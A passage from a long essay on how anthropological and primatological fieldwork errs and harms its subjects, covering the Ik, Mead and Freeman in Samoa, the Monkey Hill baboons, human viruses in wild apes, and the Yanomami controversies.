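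Townsend and colleagues describe Ik giving as "on par" with the rest of the world, a favorable reading given that the Ik gave a third less than the average. The interval is so wide that only a society that gave away fewer than four coins would have stood out. Still, if the Ik were as Turnbull described them, they should have given almost nothing. The game is also a poor measure of everyday sharing. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa give little in it, although they share constantly in daily life, and the Ik associate cash with trade and food with sharing. Townsend's observations over many months are probably better evidence than the game.

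The other 90 players heard that the recipient was in need, answered questions about the spirits first, or both. Only the combination raised giving by a statistically significant amount. Townsend and colleagues suggest that the two ideas reinforce each other in Ik life. But the players may have wanted to please a researcher who had just asked them whether spirits punish the selfish and who could see how they divided the coins. If so, they were still showing that they knew what a good person is supposed to do, like the Bangladeshi mothers who used more soap in front of a visitor.

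None of this shows what the Ik were like before the famine, and their culture could have changed since the 1960s. But the famine is the simpler explanation, because it accounts for what Turnbull saw without assuming anything peculiar to Ik culture. In 1980 the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared famines across cultures and argued that extreme hunger leaves people physically unable to cooperate.

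### Mead, Freeman and a joke in Samoa

Mead went to American Samoa in 1925, aged 23. According to *Falsification and Fieldwork in Recent American Anthropology* (1998), she wanted to test the psychologist G. Stanley Hall's theory that adolescence is inevitably stressful. A single society with a calm adolescence would refute it, and in *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928) she said she had found one. She wrote that girls there grew up with little conflict and that many had lovers before marriage without much guilt or disapproval.

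Derek Freeman, a New Zealand-born anthropologist who had worked in Western Samoa in the 1940s, attacked Mead's book in 1983, five years after her death. He argued that Samoans guarded girls' virginity closely and that informants might have misled her. The American Anthropological Association denounced his book as "poorly written, unscientific, irresponsible and misleading", according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Sex, lies and videotape* (2009).

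By 1999, when he published *The Fateful Hoaxing of Margaret Mead*, Freeman was certain that two young women, Fa'apua'a and Fofoa, had fooled Mead on the island of Ofu on 13 March 1926 by joking about their sex lives. He relied on three interviews with Fa'apua'a, who was 86 at the time of the first in 1987. In the passage he published, she said that when Mead asked where they went at night, the two women pinched each other and told her they spent their nights with boys, and that Mead believed them.

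Shankman (2013), in *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead*, examined the record of all three interviews, more than 140 handwritten pages, of which Freeman had published less than one. Galea'i Poumele, who conducted the first interview, was a senior Samoan official and Fofoa's son. He believed that Mead had portrayed his mother as promiscuous, though Mead had written no such thing about Fofoa or Fa'apua'a. He told Fa'apua'a that the aim was to correct lies in the book that insulted Samoan women. Freeman left out two of Fa'apua'a's answers. When Poumele asked whether Mead had questioned her and Fofoa about having sex with boys, she said no. In 1988 another interviewer asked whether she had told Mead that girls slept with many men before marriage, and she again said no.

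Fa'apua'a was also unsure of the basic facts. In 1988 she at first placed the joking on a different island, and her answers varied on whether it had happened once or many times. Shankman takes this as a reason to distrust the hoax story, but it also weakens the denials he uses as evidence against that story. In a comment on Shankman's article, the historian Peter Hempenstall calls the interviews "a messy area of interpretation" and points out that Unasa Leulu F. Va'a, the Samoan anthropologist who conducted the second and third interviews, believed there had been a hoax.

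The papers from the 1920s are better evidence. Martin Orans, an anthropologist who went through Mead's field notes, could trace none of the information in them to Fa'apua'a. By March 1926 Mead had already collected material from adolescent girls and talked to men about sex, and her notes show that she knew Samoans enjoyed telling tall stories. Fa'apua'a was also a *taupou*, a ceremonial virgin appointed by a high chief. If Mead had believed the joke, she would presumably have written that ceremonial virgins had lovers, but she wrote that the whole village guarded their chastity.

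Freeman's hoax claim therefore fails, as does his claim that Fa'apua'a was Mead's principal informant. He was also wrong that the system of ceremonial virginity was still intact when Mead arrived. Shankman told the BBC that it had only ever applied to the top ranks of Samoan society. Most people married under different rules. Freeman himself had written in a 1948 thesis that the system was "virtually defunct" in Western Samoa.

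But these failures don't make Mead right about Samoan values. She collected systematic data on 25 adolescent girls, and by her count a little over 40% of them were sexually active. Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel, of the National University of Samoa, think her figures were probably accurate but that she was wrong to say Samoans accepted such behaviour. They write that Samoans have tied an unmarried girl's virginity to her family's honour for well over a century, and that people prefer not to mention the gap between this ideal and actual behaviour. They think Freeman was just as wrong to insist that behaviour reflected the ideal.

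Mead saw girls break a rule and concluded that the rule was weak, while Freeman knew the rule and inferred that girls obeyed it. A record of what happened to girls whose affairs became public would have been better evidence, because the response of families and neighbours would have shown what the community enforced.

Critics can also fault Mead for writing up her research as a popular book with lessons for American parents. Orans titled his 1996 book on the controversy *Not Even Wrong* because he thought many of her general claims were too vague to test.

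### The baboons of Monkey Hill

In 1925 London Zoo released about a hundred hamadryas baboons into Monkey Hill, an oval enclosure of artificial rock. It was 100 feet long and 60 feet wide, which gave each animal less than five square metres of ground. The zoo had wanted only males but included a few females by mistake, and in 1927 it added another 35 animals, 30 of them female. Zuckerman, a young South African anatomist whose job included finding out why the zoo's primates died, studied the colony in 1929 and 1930. According to his figures, reported in Russell and Russell (1968), 30 of the 33 females that died did so as a result of fights, half of them in little more than a month. Violence also killed 8 of 61 males, and all five infants that Zuckerman examined had died of wounds.

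In *The Social Life of Monkeys and Apes* (1932), Solly Zuckerman concluded that dominance and fear rule primate societies and that the constant sexual availability of females holds these societies together. The Spectator (1981) summarises his view that the basic unit of many monkey and ape societies is a "male overlord" with his females and their young.

Zuckerman was a careful observer. He despised the anecdotes of earlier animal psychologists, trusted counts and post-mortems, and had watched wild baboons in South Africa. But Burney (2012), in *War on fear*, quotes him as taking "the deterministic point of view of the physiologist", in which social behaviour results from processes in the body. Someone with that view may not expect a zoo to change a society much. His counts were accurate for Monkey Hill, but he was wrong to apply them to baboons in general and to other primates. His book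 included some cautions about this, but Russell and Russell say that later students of monkeys ignored them.

Hans Kummer, a Swiss zoologist, also began with captive hamadryas, at Zurich Zoo. He then studied wild ones in Ethiopia between 1961 and 1977, according to Times Higher Education's *Marriage and monkey business* (1996). He and his team found a society with four levels, described in *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans*. A male, his females and their young form a family. Several families whose males are probably related form a clan, and a larger group of families forms a band. Several bands may form a troop when they gather on the same cliff for the night. Most males stay in the band they were born in, so they have known their rivals all their lives.

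Quarrels, including mild ones, took up less than 1% of the time that Kummer's wild baboons spent on social behaviour. He wrote to Russell and Russell that fights in the wild never caused serious wounds, unlike those he had seen in captivity. Kummer observed both settings himself, so a difference in how he recorded fights is unlikely to explain this. In later experiments, he and his colleagues found that a male who had seen a female with another male usually left her alone afterwards, even if he was dominant over that male. On Monkey Hill, strangers competed for a handful of females, so few lasting pairs can have formed for other males to respect.

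The feature of Monkey Hill that caused the killing is harder to identify. Scott (1968), in *That Old-Time Aggression*, attributes it to the animals being strangers to one another. Hall (1964), in *Aggression in monkey and ape societies*, reports a case that supports this from Bloemfontein Zoo, where the arrival of an unfamiliar male and female set off fighting that killed most of a group of 17 baboons. Crowding alone is a weaker explanation. *Conflict management by hamadryas baboons (Papio hamadryas hamadryas) during crowding* followed nine captive animals between an outdoor enclosure and indoor quarters less than a tenth of the size, and describes their response to crowding as a strategy to reduce tension. But those animals knew each other, lived in two settled harems and were indoors only for short periods. Monkey Hill combined crowding, strangers and a shortage of females, so its records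 cannot separate their effects.

Zuckerman was right that male hamadryas baboons coerce females, but wrong to treat lethal fighting as normal for the species and to extend his account to monkeys and apes in general. Wild males do take females from one another by force, and *Male Takeovers Are Reproductively Costly to Females in Hamadryas Baboons* shows that these takeovers harm females' reproduction, although its data come from another zoo, in Madrid.

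Some of those who corrected him went too far the other way. Hall watched wild baboons for more than 2,000 hours and reported no aggressive encounters between groups. Russell and Russell added Jane Goodall's first 3,000 hours with chimpanzees, in which she saw one fight, and concluded that violence appears only in societies under stress. The killings at Gombe began a few years later. The 2014 survey counted only about one killing for every three years of study, so an observer could easily spend 3,000 hours (less than a year of daylight) with a violent community and see none.

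### Errors and checks

These cases involve four kinds of error, and a different check exposed each.

| Error | Example | What exposed it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative time | Turnbull took behaviour in a famine for Ik culture | Restudies in better years | 13 years to Heine's paper, 48 to the coin games |
| Unrepresentative members | Mead took the conduct of adolescent girls for what Samoans in general accepted | Other informants, including Samoan scholars | 55 years |
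| Altered setting | Zuckerman took a zoo colony for baboon society | Comparison with wild groups | About 30 years |
| Observer's expectations | Freeman took answers to leading questions as proof of a hoax | Mead's field notes and the full interview records | 7 years for the notes, 24 for the interviews |

A second observer may find something different because the group has changed, not because the first observer was wrong. Freeman and Mead worked about fifteen years apart, on different islands, so some of their disagreement could reflect real differences. A second observer can also miss the first one's mistakes. Lowell Holmes worked in the same part of Samoa as Mead in 1954 to check her findings, and largely supported them.

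The choice of sites can change what researchers conclude from a comparison. Bonobos have a reputation for peace and chimpanzees for violence, and male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda showed more physical aggression than male bonobos at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* also cites a comparison in which male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the same country as Wamba, were aggressive about three times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe. A researcher with only one of these comparisons would misjudge which species was more aggressive, or at least be far too confident. Zuckerman's critics had a stronger case because they could draw on many wild groups and on studies of baboons both in cages and in the wild, such as Kummer and Rowell's *A quantitative comparison of the behaviour of wild and caged baboon groups*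 (1967).

The observer's expectations probably affected all these accounts. Mead needed an exception to Hall's theory. SAPIENS's *Does Generosity Come Naturally?* (2019) mentions that Turnbull had earlier lived with the Mbuti of the Congo region, known for their egalitarianism. The Ik may have looked worse by contrast, though that is only a guess. Open field notes let others see what an observer wrote down before deciding what it meant, but only if they read the notes. The historian Virginia Yans points out that Mead's papers were in the Library of Congress by 1983, yet Freeman did not consult her Samoan notes for his first book, and few of the anthropologists who argued about the book did either. Shankman admits that he also assumed for years that Freeman had published the relevant part of the first interview.

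Corrections were slow partly because few people went to check. The Ik live in a remote area where raids are common. *Numerical Data, Maintenance Activities and Locomotion of the Wild Chacma Baboon* notes that researchers had reported few systematic field observations of that species since Zuckerman's book. Dramatic portraits, like the later one of the Yanomami of the Amazon as a fierce people, also reach more readers than the papers that dispute them. In 2017, more than thirty years after Heine's restudy, a sociologist still cited *The Mountain People* as "an anthropological classic".

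It also matters whether the people described can reply. Samoa had scholars of its own, and Meleisea and Schoeffel published their criticism of both Mead and Freeman within months of Freeman's first book. The Ik had no comparable way to respond. When Townsend's results came out in 2020, she said the Ik had still not had much chance to "talk back", according to Baylor University's *‘Selfish and Loveless’ Society in Uganda Really Is Not*.

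## What harm does close study do to wild primates, and what reduces it?

The baboons of Monkey Hill died in an enclosure that people had built and stocked badly. People who only follow and watch wild primates can also harm them. The primates may catch human diseases, suffer stress, or lose the fear that protects them from hunters. If people feed them, they may come to depend on the food and get into conflict with farmers and tourists. But researchers can also keep hunters away, so a group may still be better off being studied.

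### Human viruses in wild apes

Primatologists had long suspected that they were infecting the apes they followed, but this was hard to confirm because carcasses rot quickly in a tropical forest and few sites had anyone trained to examine them. The Taï Chimpanzee Project in Côte d'Ivoire began examining carcasses after an outbreak in 1994 killed about a quarter of a community of 43 chimpanzees. A researcher who took samples from one carcass caught a previously unknown Ebola virus and survived (Gogarten, Düx and colleagues, 2024, *An ounce of prevention is better*). Since 2000 the project has tracked illness systematically, with a vet on site nearly all year.

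In 2008 Köndgen and colleagues reported that Taï chimpanzees from separate outbreaks had carried respiratory syncytial virus and human metapneumovirus, which commonly cause respiratory illness in children. According to the Max Planck Society's *Great Apes endangered by human viruses*, this was the first direct evidence that people had passed a virus to wild apes. *Risk factors for respiratory illness in a community of wild chimpanzees* reports that three respiratory outbreaks at Taï, in 1999, 2004 and 2006, killed 17 chimpanzees.

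Finding a virus in a dead animal does not prove that the virus killed it. Goldberg's *Commentary on “Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes”* (2008) opens with the bacteriologist Robert Koch's criteria, one of which is that the microbe should produce the same disease in a healthy host. Nobody would run that test on wild chimpanzees, but captive chimpanzees that laboratories had infected with MPV fell ill.

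The origin of the infection is clearer in two outbreaks that began in December 2016 in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where the Ngogo and Kanyawara communities live ten kilometres apart. Negrey, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous outbreaks of respiratory disease in wild chimpanzees*, report that 44% of the chimpanzees observed at Ngogo showed respiratory signs such as coughing, and that 25 of the community's 205 members died. Thirteen of the 25 simply vanished, but none was an adolescent female, the only kind of chimpanzee that moves between communities. These deaths may have hastened the Ngogo split, as Down To Earth's *When bonds break* reports. At Kanyawara 69% showed signs, yet the infection itself killed none of the 55. (Other chimpanzees attacked and killed a female who was still weak from it.)

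At the time people assumed that one disease was spreading through the park. Negrey and colleagues tested droppings from the same animals before and during the outbreaks. Seven of 11 sick chimpanzees at Ngogo had MPV, and 5 of 14 at Kanyawara had a different human virus, respirovirus 3. None had tested positive for either virus beforehand. The team then compared the viruses' genomes with published ones. The Ngogo virus was 98.69% identical to a sample from a person in Brazil, and the Kanyawara virus 99.38% identical to one from a person in the United States. Both fell within known human lineages, so the two viruses must have come from people separately. (They needn't have come from the Americas, since laboratories there have sequenced far more samples.)

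The virus's genome cannot show who brought it, or whether another animal carried it part of the way. The Ngogo virus was also 98.67% identical to one from a mountain gorilla in Rwanda. Neither chimpanzee community received tourists or food, and visitors to both were already supposed to follow hygiene rules. *Common cold viruses circulating in children threaten wild chimpanzees* suggests that adults who feel well probably carry children's colds into the forest. *Pediatric Respiratory Pathogens Circulate in Children and Adults* reports that, of 432 people tested in 2022 who lived near apes at four sites in western Uganda, between 21% and 44% carried a respiratory pathogen, depending on the site.

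Köster, Lapuente and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Borne Pathogens*, call respiratory disease the leading cause of death in habituated wild chimpanzees and the second most common in mountain gorillas. They also warn that studies have seldom proved a human origin beyond doubt, because few have sampled apes and the people around them at the same time. Diseases that researchers didn't introduce also kill many animals. At Taï, a form of anthrax that vets discovered by examining carcasses accounts for nearly 40% of mammal deaths. Nobody can calculate how many extra deaths close study causes, because there are no comparable records for apes that people don't follow, but the two viruses at Kibale leave little doubt that it can cause some.

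### Stress in animals that no longer flee

An animal that no longer runs from people may still find them stressful. Mammals under stress release the hormone cortisol. Its breakdown products typically peak in the droppings one or two days later, so researchers can measure the response without touching the animal. A brief rise is a normal reaction to a fright. In chronic stress, cortisol stays high, hardly rises after a new fright or is slow to fall, and this can harm immunity, growth and reproduction. Exertion, hunger and bad weather also raise cortisol.

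Bertrand, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Tourist and Researcher Presence on Fecal Glucocorticoid Metabolite Levels*, analysed 456 samples from 33 adult crested macaques on Sulawesi. Tourists visited one of the three groups almost daily, another several days a week, and the third about once every two months. When tourists walked in among the monkeys, glucocorticoid metabolite levels in some females rose and later fell. Males had higher levels when more tourists were in the group, but not significantly higher than on undisturbed days. Reactions to researchers varied with the group, the sex of the animal and whether tourists were also present.

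In the two groups that saw tourists regularly, levels were also higher in months with more tourists in the forest, even when none were near the monkeys. Most tourists come in the dry season, so food or weather may explain part of this.

Bertrand and colleagues found little evidence of chronic stress. However, to keep their samples comparable, they used only those taken after one to four consecutive days of exposure to tourists. The most visited group averaged almost seven days in a row with tourists or with guards chasing it off crops. The analysis therefore provides the least evidence about the longest runs of disturbance, when lasting stress seems most likely.

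The results for gorillas are more worrying. Kathryn Shutt measured the same hormone products in western lowland gorillas at Dzanga-Sangha in the Central African Republic. *Biosocial Conservation* (Setchell, Fairet and colleagues, 2016) reviews the project. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary, two groups used to tourists, one habituated recently and one for longer, had higher levels than a group with no human contact. The groups may also have differed in diet or rivalries, so this comparison is weaker evidence than following one group from before habituation until after it. But levels in the visited groups rose further when tourists broke the rule against coming within seven metres, which differences between groups can't explain.

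The effect of tourism across primate species is uncertain. Bertrand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Kaisin and colleagues that found higher stress hormones where people hunted primates or had destroyed their habitat, but no significant overall effect of tourism. Together, the studies provide better evidence of short-lived stress than of lasting damage. To find out whether short rises in stress hormones matter, researchers would also have to compare births and survival.

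### Losing fear and gaining food

Hernández Tienda and colleagues, who habituated the moor macaques on Sulawesi, warn that animals that don't fear people may be easier for poachers to kill. Poachers have killed gorillas that researchers and tourists knew well. In Rwanda, they speared Digit, a young silverback that the American primatologist Dian Fossey had studied for years, on the last day of 1977. During the wars in eastern Congo in the 1990s, poachers killed many of the gorillas that tourists used to visit in Kahuzi-Biega National Park.

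It is hard to say how much habituation contributed to these deaths. Poachers at Kahuzi-Biega also killed many gorillas that still avoided people, and a death is more likely to be noticed in a group whose members have names. Some primates can also tell people apart. The baboons at Lajuma, for example, ignored researchers but barked at farm workers. But this protects them only if a hunter looks or acts differently from a researcher before getting within range.

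Feeding also causes problems. At Takasakiyama in southern Japan, people began feeding wild macaques in the early 1950s, partly to draw them off farmers' fields. The population grew from roughly 200 to about 2,000 over the next four decades, and managers have since cut the rations. At Gombe, banana feeding and the season were the two strongest predictors of respiratory illness in chimpanzees, according to research that Negrey and colleagues cite. Feeding brings animals close to each other and to people, which would help infections spread.

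Habituated primates may also wander into fields, where they can catch more human infections and anger farmers. Emilie Fairet found that farmers in villages around Loango National Park in Gabon gave crop damage by wildlife as their main reason for disliking protected areas, Setchell and colleagues report. The authorities had set up the park without consulting these farmers. Elephants did some of the damage and researchers had not caused the problem, but a project that makes monkeys bolder near such villages could easily make it worse.

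### Do researchers keep hunters away?

Köndgen's team also reported that research and tourism at Taï strongly suppressed chimpanzee poaching. The Max Planck Society says this protection outweighed the deaths from human viruses. Fabian Leendertz, a member of the team, added in *Common human viruses threaten endangered great apes* (2008) that research gives apes and their reserves more "political weight". The researchers were assessing the effects of their own presence, but they also published evidence that it had killed chimpanzees.

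*Thirty years of arboreal wildlife trends in an African rainforest* (Dehaudt, Bose and colleagues, 2025) used monthly surveys of monkeys, hornbills and parrots around a research station in a protected rainforest in Cameroon where illegal hunting is common. Between 1995 and 1999, just after the station opened, 10 of 12 species became more abundant. The station then closed, and by 2017 many species had fallen below their 1999 levels. After it reopened that year, none of the species recovered, and many kept declining until at least 2024.

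The rise and the first fall are consistent with researchers deterring hunters. But the team had no control sites (similar forest without a station), so changes in hunting across the region could have produced the same pattern. Animals that get used to people are also easier to see, so surveyors might have counted more of them during the early rise even if their number had not increased.

The later decline is harder to reconcile with strong protection. Dehaudt and colleagues attribute it to a shift in Central Africa towards commercial hunting with guns, which kill animals in trees more effectively than snares do. They conclude that researchers can protect wildlife in some circumstances. They recommend long-term support for stations, work with local communities to reduce hunting, and stricter enforcement against the trade in parrots and hornbill casques.

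Habituated animals can do very well where protection is intensive. Köster and colleagues report that between 1967 and 2008, gorillas in the Virunga Mountains that received only conventional protection declined by 0.7% a year, while habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year. At those rates, over forty years the first population would lose a quarter of its members and the second would grow fivefold. Köster and colleagues credit the difference to extreme conservation measures, which included veterinary care and monitoring of individual animals. Habituation made much of this care possible, since vets can hardly treat a gorilla that flees from them. Without the care and the guards, though, habituation would probably have left the gorillas worse off.

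### What the rules require and whether people keep them

In response to the outbreaks, the Taï team vaccinated staff, monitored their health and quarantined them for five days in a separate camp. It also required masks and a minimum distance from the chimpanzees, and staff had to remove human faeces from the forest. Gogarten and colleagues write that these measures became the basis of guidelines from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which advises governments and parks. The minimum distance has since grown. In 2008 Leendertz's group kept at least 20 feet (about six metres) away, according to Live Science's *Human Viruses Kill Great Apes*. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, gorilla sites in the Congo Basin have asked for at least ten metres. They also disinfect hands and boots and test visitors for the coronavirus.

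Hernández Tienda and colleagues' rules for the macaques also dealt with stress and dependence. The researchers never fed the monkeys or approached within ten metres of them. If a monkey came closer than that, which happened in 7% of encounters, they stood still. If it tried to come within five metres, they moved away. They stopped approaching as soon as any animal showed distress. They had tried recording remotely first, but camera traps did not show enough detail and the vegetation was too dense for drones.

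Formal ethics review is less demanding than these rules. Hernández Tienda and colleagues followed the American Society of Primatologists' principles and needed approval from the Indonesian authorities. Committees at Harvard and the University of New Mexico approved the protocols for the Kibale study, but Boston University and the University of Michigan exempted it from review. A more recent study of sick gorillas needed no ethical approval because it was non-invasive. But researchers can infect apes without touching them, even though reviewers have good reason to worry most about researchers who catch or drug animals.

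Tourists and guides often ignore the rules. On Sulawesi, Bertrand and colleagues saw guides encourage visitors to feed and touch the macaques, although the park forbids both. Guides were supposed to take at most four tourists each, but the team frequently saw larger numbers among the monkeys. In the Central African Republic, Shutt collected gorilla droppings and also interviewed and accompanied people to find out why visitors want to get so close. That seems a sensible use of ethnography, since many tourists have paid for the closeness that a distance rule limits. Leendertz proposed certifying sites that follow hygiene rules, similar to green labels for timber.

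It is harder to establish whether the rules work when people follow them. The Kibale outbreaks happened even though both sites had measures based on the IUCN's recommendations. Health checks would miss the adults who carry children's colds without symptoms, so masks and distance probably matter more. *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas* (Jochum, Singa-Niatou and colleagues, 2026) describes three further outbreaks in the Congo Basin in 2019. They affected 22 of the 29 gorillas in three groups, and all 22 recovered. The outbreaks involved at least two types of the virus, so people probably infected the gorillas more than once.

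Jochum and colleagues think the stricter rules adopted during the pandemic have helped, because they know of no coronavirus outbreak in habituated wild apes, although staff and visitors at ape sites caught the virus. This is encouraging, but parks had few visitors for part of that time, and a mild infection in an ape could go unnoticed. Testing a rule properly would require comparing similar sites with and without it, and few researchers would want to run the sites without it.

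The lockdown was close to an experiment, but its results are ambiguous. Kanyawara's chimpanzees showed no respiratory signs from April to December 2020, and illness rose significantly in 2021 after restrictions eased. However, the drop from the months before lockdown was not significant. Respiratory illness at Kanyawara also usually peaks in March, and both comparison periods included a March while the lockdown period did not, so the season alone might account for much of the pattern.

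Even without such a test, masks and vaccination are a small burden compared with the loss of an eighth of a community. Jochum and colleagues suggest particular vigilance during the months when RSV circulates locally and the weeks after schools reopen, when more children carry colds. They also recommend better surveillance and vaccination in nearby villages, which would benefit residents as well as the apes.

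### Whether to habituate a group at all

No set of rules settles whether researchers should habituate a group at all. The animals cannot consent. Stopping when an animal shows distress is about the closest fieldworkers can come to accepting a refusal, but habituation works by making the signs of distress disappear. A macaque that no longer threatens people may have learned that they are harmless, or only that threats don't make them leave. Keeping ten metres away may not prevent all disturbance, since one of the Lajuma baboons moved away from an approaching observer at more than fifteen metres.

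Researchers who favour habituation can argue that hunting and habitat loss threaten many groups far more than a few careful observers do, and that people protect animals they know. Their critics can answer that this protection lasts only as long as the project, while the animals may remain unafraid of people for years afterwards. The case for habituation seems strongest where hunters already threaten a group and local people have the money and authority to guard it permanently. It is weakest for a short study, or for a question that researchers could answer with camera traps and droppings.

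Hernández Tienda and colleagues began habituating macaques only after securing long-term funds and staff, so that they could keep watching for poachers. Seven months later, just as they judged the macaques to be habituated, the pandemic forced them to leave, and local researchers could monitor the groups only occasionally. Better planning would hardly have prevented this. Apes need protection for even longer than macaques. The oldest chimpanzee at Ngogo in 2016 was thought to be 67, which was older than any chimpanzee field project.

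## What harm has ethnography done to the people it described, and what reduces it?

Unlike wild apes, people can refuse to be studied, go to court or publish a reply, yet ethnographers have still harmed some of the people they wrote about. Some accounts were unfair. Others may have been accurate, and the harm came from publishing them or from how others used the material.

### The "fierce people"

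The Yanomami live in the rainforest on both sides of the Brazil-Venezuela border. Napoleon Chagnon, an American anthropologist, began working with them in 1964, and his 1968 book *Yanomamö: The Fierce People* became one of the best-selling texts in anthropology. His 1988 paper *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* reported that violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men in the villages he studied, and that 44% of men aged 25 or over had taken part in killing someone. A man who has killed goes through a purification ritual and becomes an *unokai*. The 137 living unokais had an average of 4.91 children each, compared with 1.59 for the 243 other men.

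Age explains a good part of that gap. More than half of the killers were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men. Chagnon published the figures by age group, so readers can adjust for this. If the killers had fathered children at the same rate as other men their age, they would have averaged about 3.0 children. They averaged about 1.6 times that, still a clear difference but much smaller than the threefold one in the totals.

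R. Brian Ferguson, who later questioned the counts of chimpanzee killings, objected that headmen have more wives and are usually killers, which could make killing look more rewarding than it is. Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, a blog review that mostly favours Chagnon, answers that killing may be part of how a man becomes headman, in which case leaving headmen out would hide a real effect. Ferguson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the figures leave out living children whose fathers are dead. If killers tend to die young, this would also exaggerate the rewards of killing. Chagnon looked at 15 recent victims and thought few if any had been killers, but he did not have their histories. The blog's author knows of no adequate test since then.

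The pattern also does not hold in every society. *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* analyses the raiding histories of 95 warriors in a society that may have the highest homicide rate known to anthropology, and finds that the more aggressive men had lower reproductive success. Chagnon wrote that he could only speculate about the cause of his correlation. The correlation seems real for the men he counted, but it is weak evidence for any general claim about violence and human evolution.

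Chagnon's paper gives a more mixed picture of Yanomami values than the word "fierce" suggests. He reports that people call some men valuable partly for avenging deaths, and ridicule men who keep dropping out of raids. But a man can refuse without stigma to raid a village where his close kin live. Chagnon also describes a young man who asked the territorial governor to send law and police so that his people would no longer live in fear of revenge.

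The paper came out during a gold rush, when nearly 20,000 miners were invading the land of some 9,000 Yanomami in Brazil. A government committee was preparing to define the land's borders, and two major Brazilian newspapers ran stories about Yanomami violence. Manuela Carneiro da Cunha of the Brazilian Anthropological Association protested that mining interests were using the image of the Yanomami as violent to excuse the invasion. Her letter appeared with Chagnon's reply in *Correspondence*, by Kehoe, Carneiro da Cunha and Chagnon (1989). She also wrote that in the 1970s, less than a year after *Time* ran an article based on Chagnon's work, officials of Funai, the Brazilian government's Indian agency, had cited Yanomami violence to justify cutting the land into 21 small reserves. According to Martins (2001), in *The Impact of Chagnon's Work in Brazil*, the military chief of staff declared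 soon after the 1988 newspaper stories that the Yanomami were too violent and should be separated.

This is decent evidence that officials used the image, but it does not show that they would have acted differently without it. Raymond Hames, a collaborator of Chagnon's, argued that governments take native land however anthropologists portray its owners, and that generals don't read scientific journals. Martins replied that they do read newspapers. Both points seem right. The miners and the army had their own reasons for wanting the land broken up, and a foreign scientist's findings gave them a respectable argument at a bad time for the Yanomami. Brazil did not recognise a single continuous Yanomami territory until 1992. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples' rights, says that diseases brought by invaders killed one in five Brazilian Yanomami in the 1980s.

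Carneiro da Cunha weakened her case by writing that Chagnon had called violence the main cause of death, when he had given a figure only for adult men. To counter him, she cited a thesis in which violence caused 12% of all deaths, but Chagnon replied that the figure in the same thesis was 29% for males aged 15 or over. He agreed that some of the press coverage was irresponsible, but he refused to conceal violence for a good cause, because people who discovered the concealment would stop believing anything anthropologists said about the Yanomami.

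That is a good argument against lying, but nobody needed to lie. A researcher who reports an unflattering fact still chooses the book's title and how strongly to object when others misuse the work. Martins complains that Chagnon kept stressing violence after Brazilian colleagues had warned him, never wrote to the Brazilian papers to object to the political use of his work, and used a 1995 interview in the magazine *Veja* to attack the organisations defending Yanomami land.

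### The accusations of 2000

Far more serious charges, separate from the Brazilian complaint, followed in *Darkness in El Dorado* (2000) by the writer Patrick Tierney. He suggested that the geneticist James Neel, with Chagnon's help, had probably set off a deadly measles epidemic among the Yanomami in 1968 by using a dangerous vaccine to test eugenic theories. He also suggested that the two had withheld treatment. Two anthropologists sent these claims to the American Anthropological Association (AAA) in a memo that soon reached the newspapers.

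The charges about the epidemic were false. Dreger (2011), *Darkness's Descent on the American Anthropological Association*, a historian's account based on about 40 interviews and more than a thousand documents and recordings, shows that measles had broken out before the expedition arrived. Neel already knew that the Yanomami were vulnerable to it, had asked experts which vaccine to use and had arranged funding for it. He, Chagnon and the others then raced to get ahead of the disease. The National Academy of Sciences, the American Society of Human Genetics and the University of Michigan all rejected Tierney's account. Dreger also checked the source Tierney cited for his claim that Chagnon had vaccinated people, and found that it named no vaccinator.

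The AAA nevertheless set up a task force to look into the book's allegations. According to the American Anthropological Association's *El Dorado Task Force Releases its Final Report* (2002), the task force concluded that the vaccinations had saved many lives, but it criticised Chagnon for giving a false and damaging image of the Yanomami. It also found one breach of ethics. After Venezuela refused him a research permit in 1990, Chagnon had reached Yanomami territory on military aircraft through a foundation with ties to the country's president, and had made many flights without any quarantine.

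Dreger reports that the task force never formally invited Chagnon to defend himself, and that its chair, Jane Hill, privately called Tierney's book "just a piece of sleaze". In 2005 members of the American Anthropological Association (AAA) voted 846 to 338 to withdraw acceptance of the task force's report. *AAA Rescinds Acceptance of the El Dorado Report* gives the resolution's reasons as conflicts of interest, a lack of due process and unrepresentative Yanomami witnesses. The resolution states that it does not address the merits of the charges, so the vote discredited the inquiry without showing that the finding about the flights was wrong. Some anthropologists still thought parts of the book were accurate. When Thomas Gregor and Daniel Gross submitted a separate resolution asking the AAA to repudiate the accusations against Neel and Chagnon, Barbara Rose Johnston objected that the task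 force had verified some of Tierney's allegations.

None of this rebuts Carneiro da Cunha's complaint about the "fierce" image, which she made more than a decade before Tierney's book. Tierney's falsehoods probably hurt her cause more than they helped it, because they gave Chagnon's defenders claims that were much easier to refute. The falsehoods also damaged the reputations of two men who had tried to stop an epidemic.

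### A book of secrets

Charles Mountford, an Australian public servant who then had no formal training in anthropology, worked among the Pitjantjatjara of the central desert in the 1940s. Men there told him about rituals that women, children and uninitiated men are not allowed to know. In 1976 he published this material in *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. He warned that, in areas where traditional religion was still significant, the book should be used "only after consultation with local male religious leaders". He evidently understood the norm, but his warning could not prevent the people it excluded from reading the book.

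The Pitjantjatjara Council asked the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory to stop the sale because its members feared that disclosure would undermine the religious and social life of their communities. Copyright could not help them, because it generally belongs to the person who writes something down, however he came to know it. They relied instead on the law of *breach of confidence*, which lets a court stop someone from using secret information without permission if he received it on the understanding that he would keep it secret. Antons, in *Foster v Mountford*, describes the resulting injunction as the first Australian decision to take Aboriginal customary rights to secrecy into account. The judge heard only the Pitjantjatjara side, and few if any of the men who had talked to Mountford were still alive to say what he had promised them.

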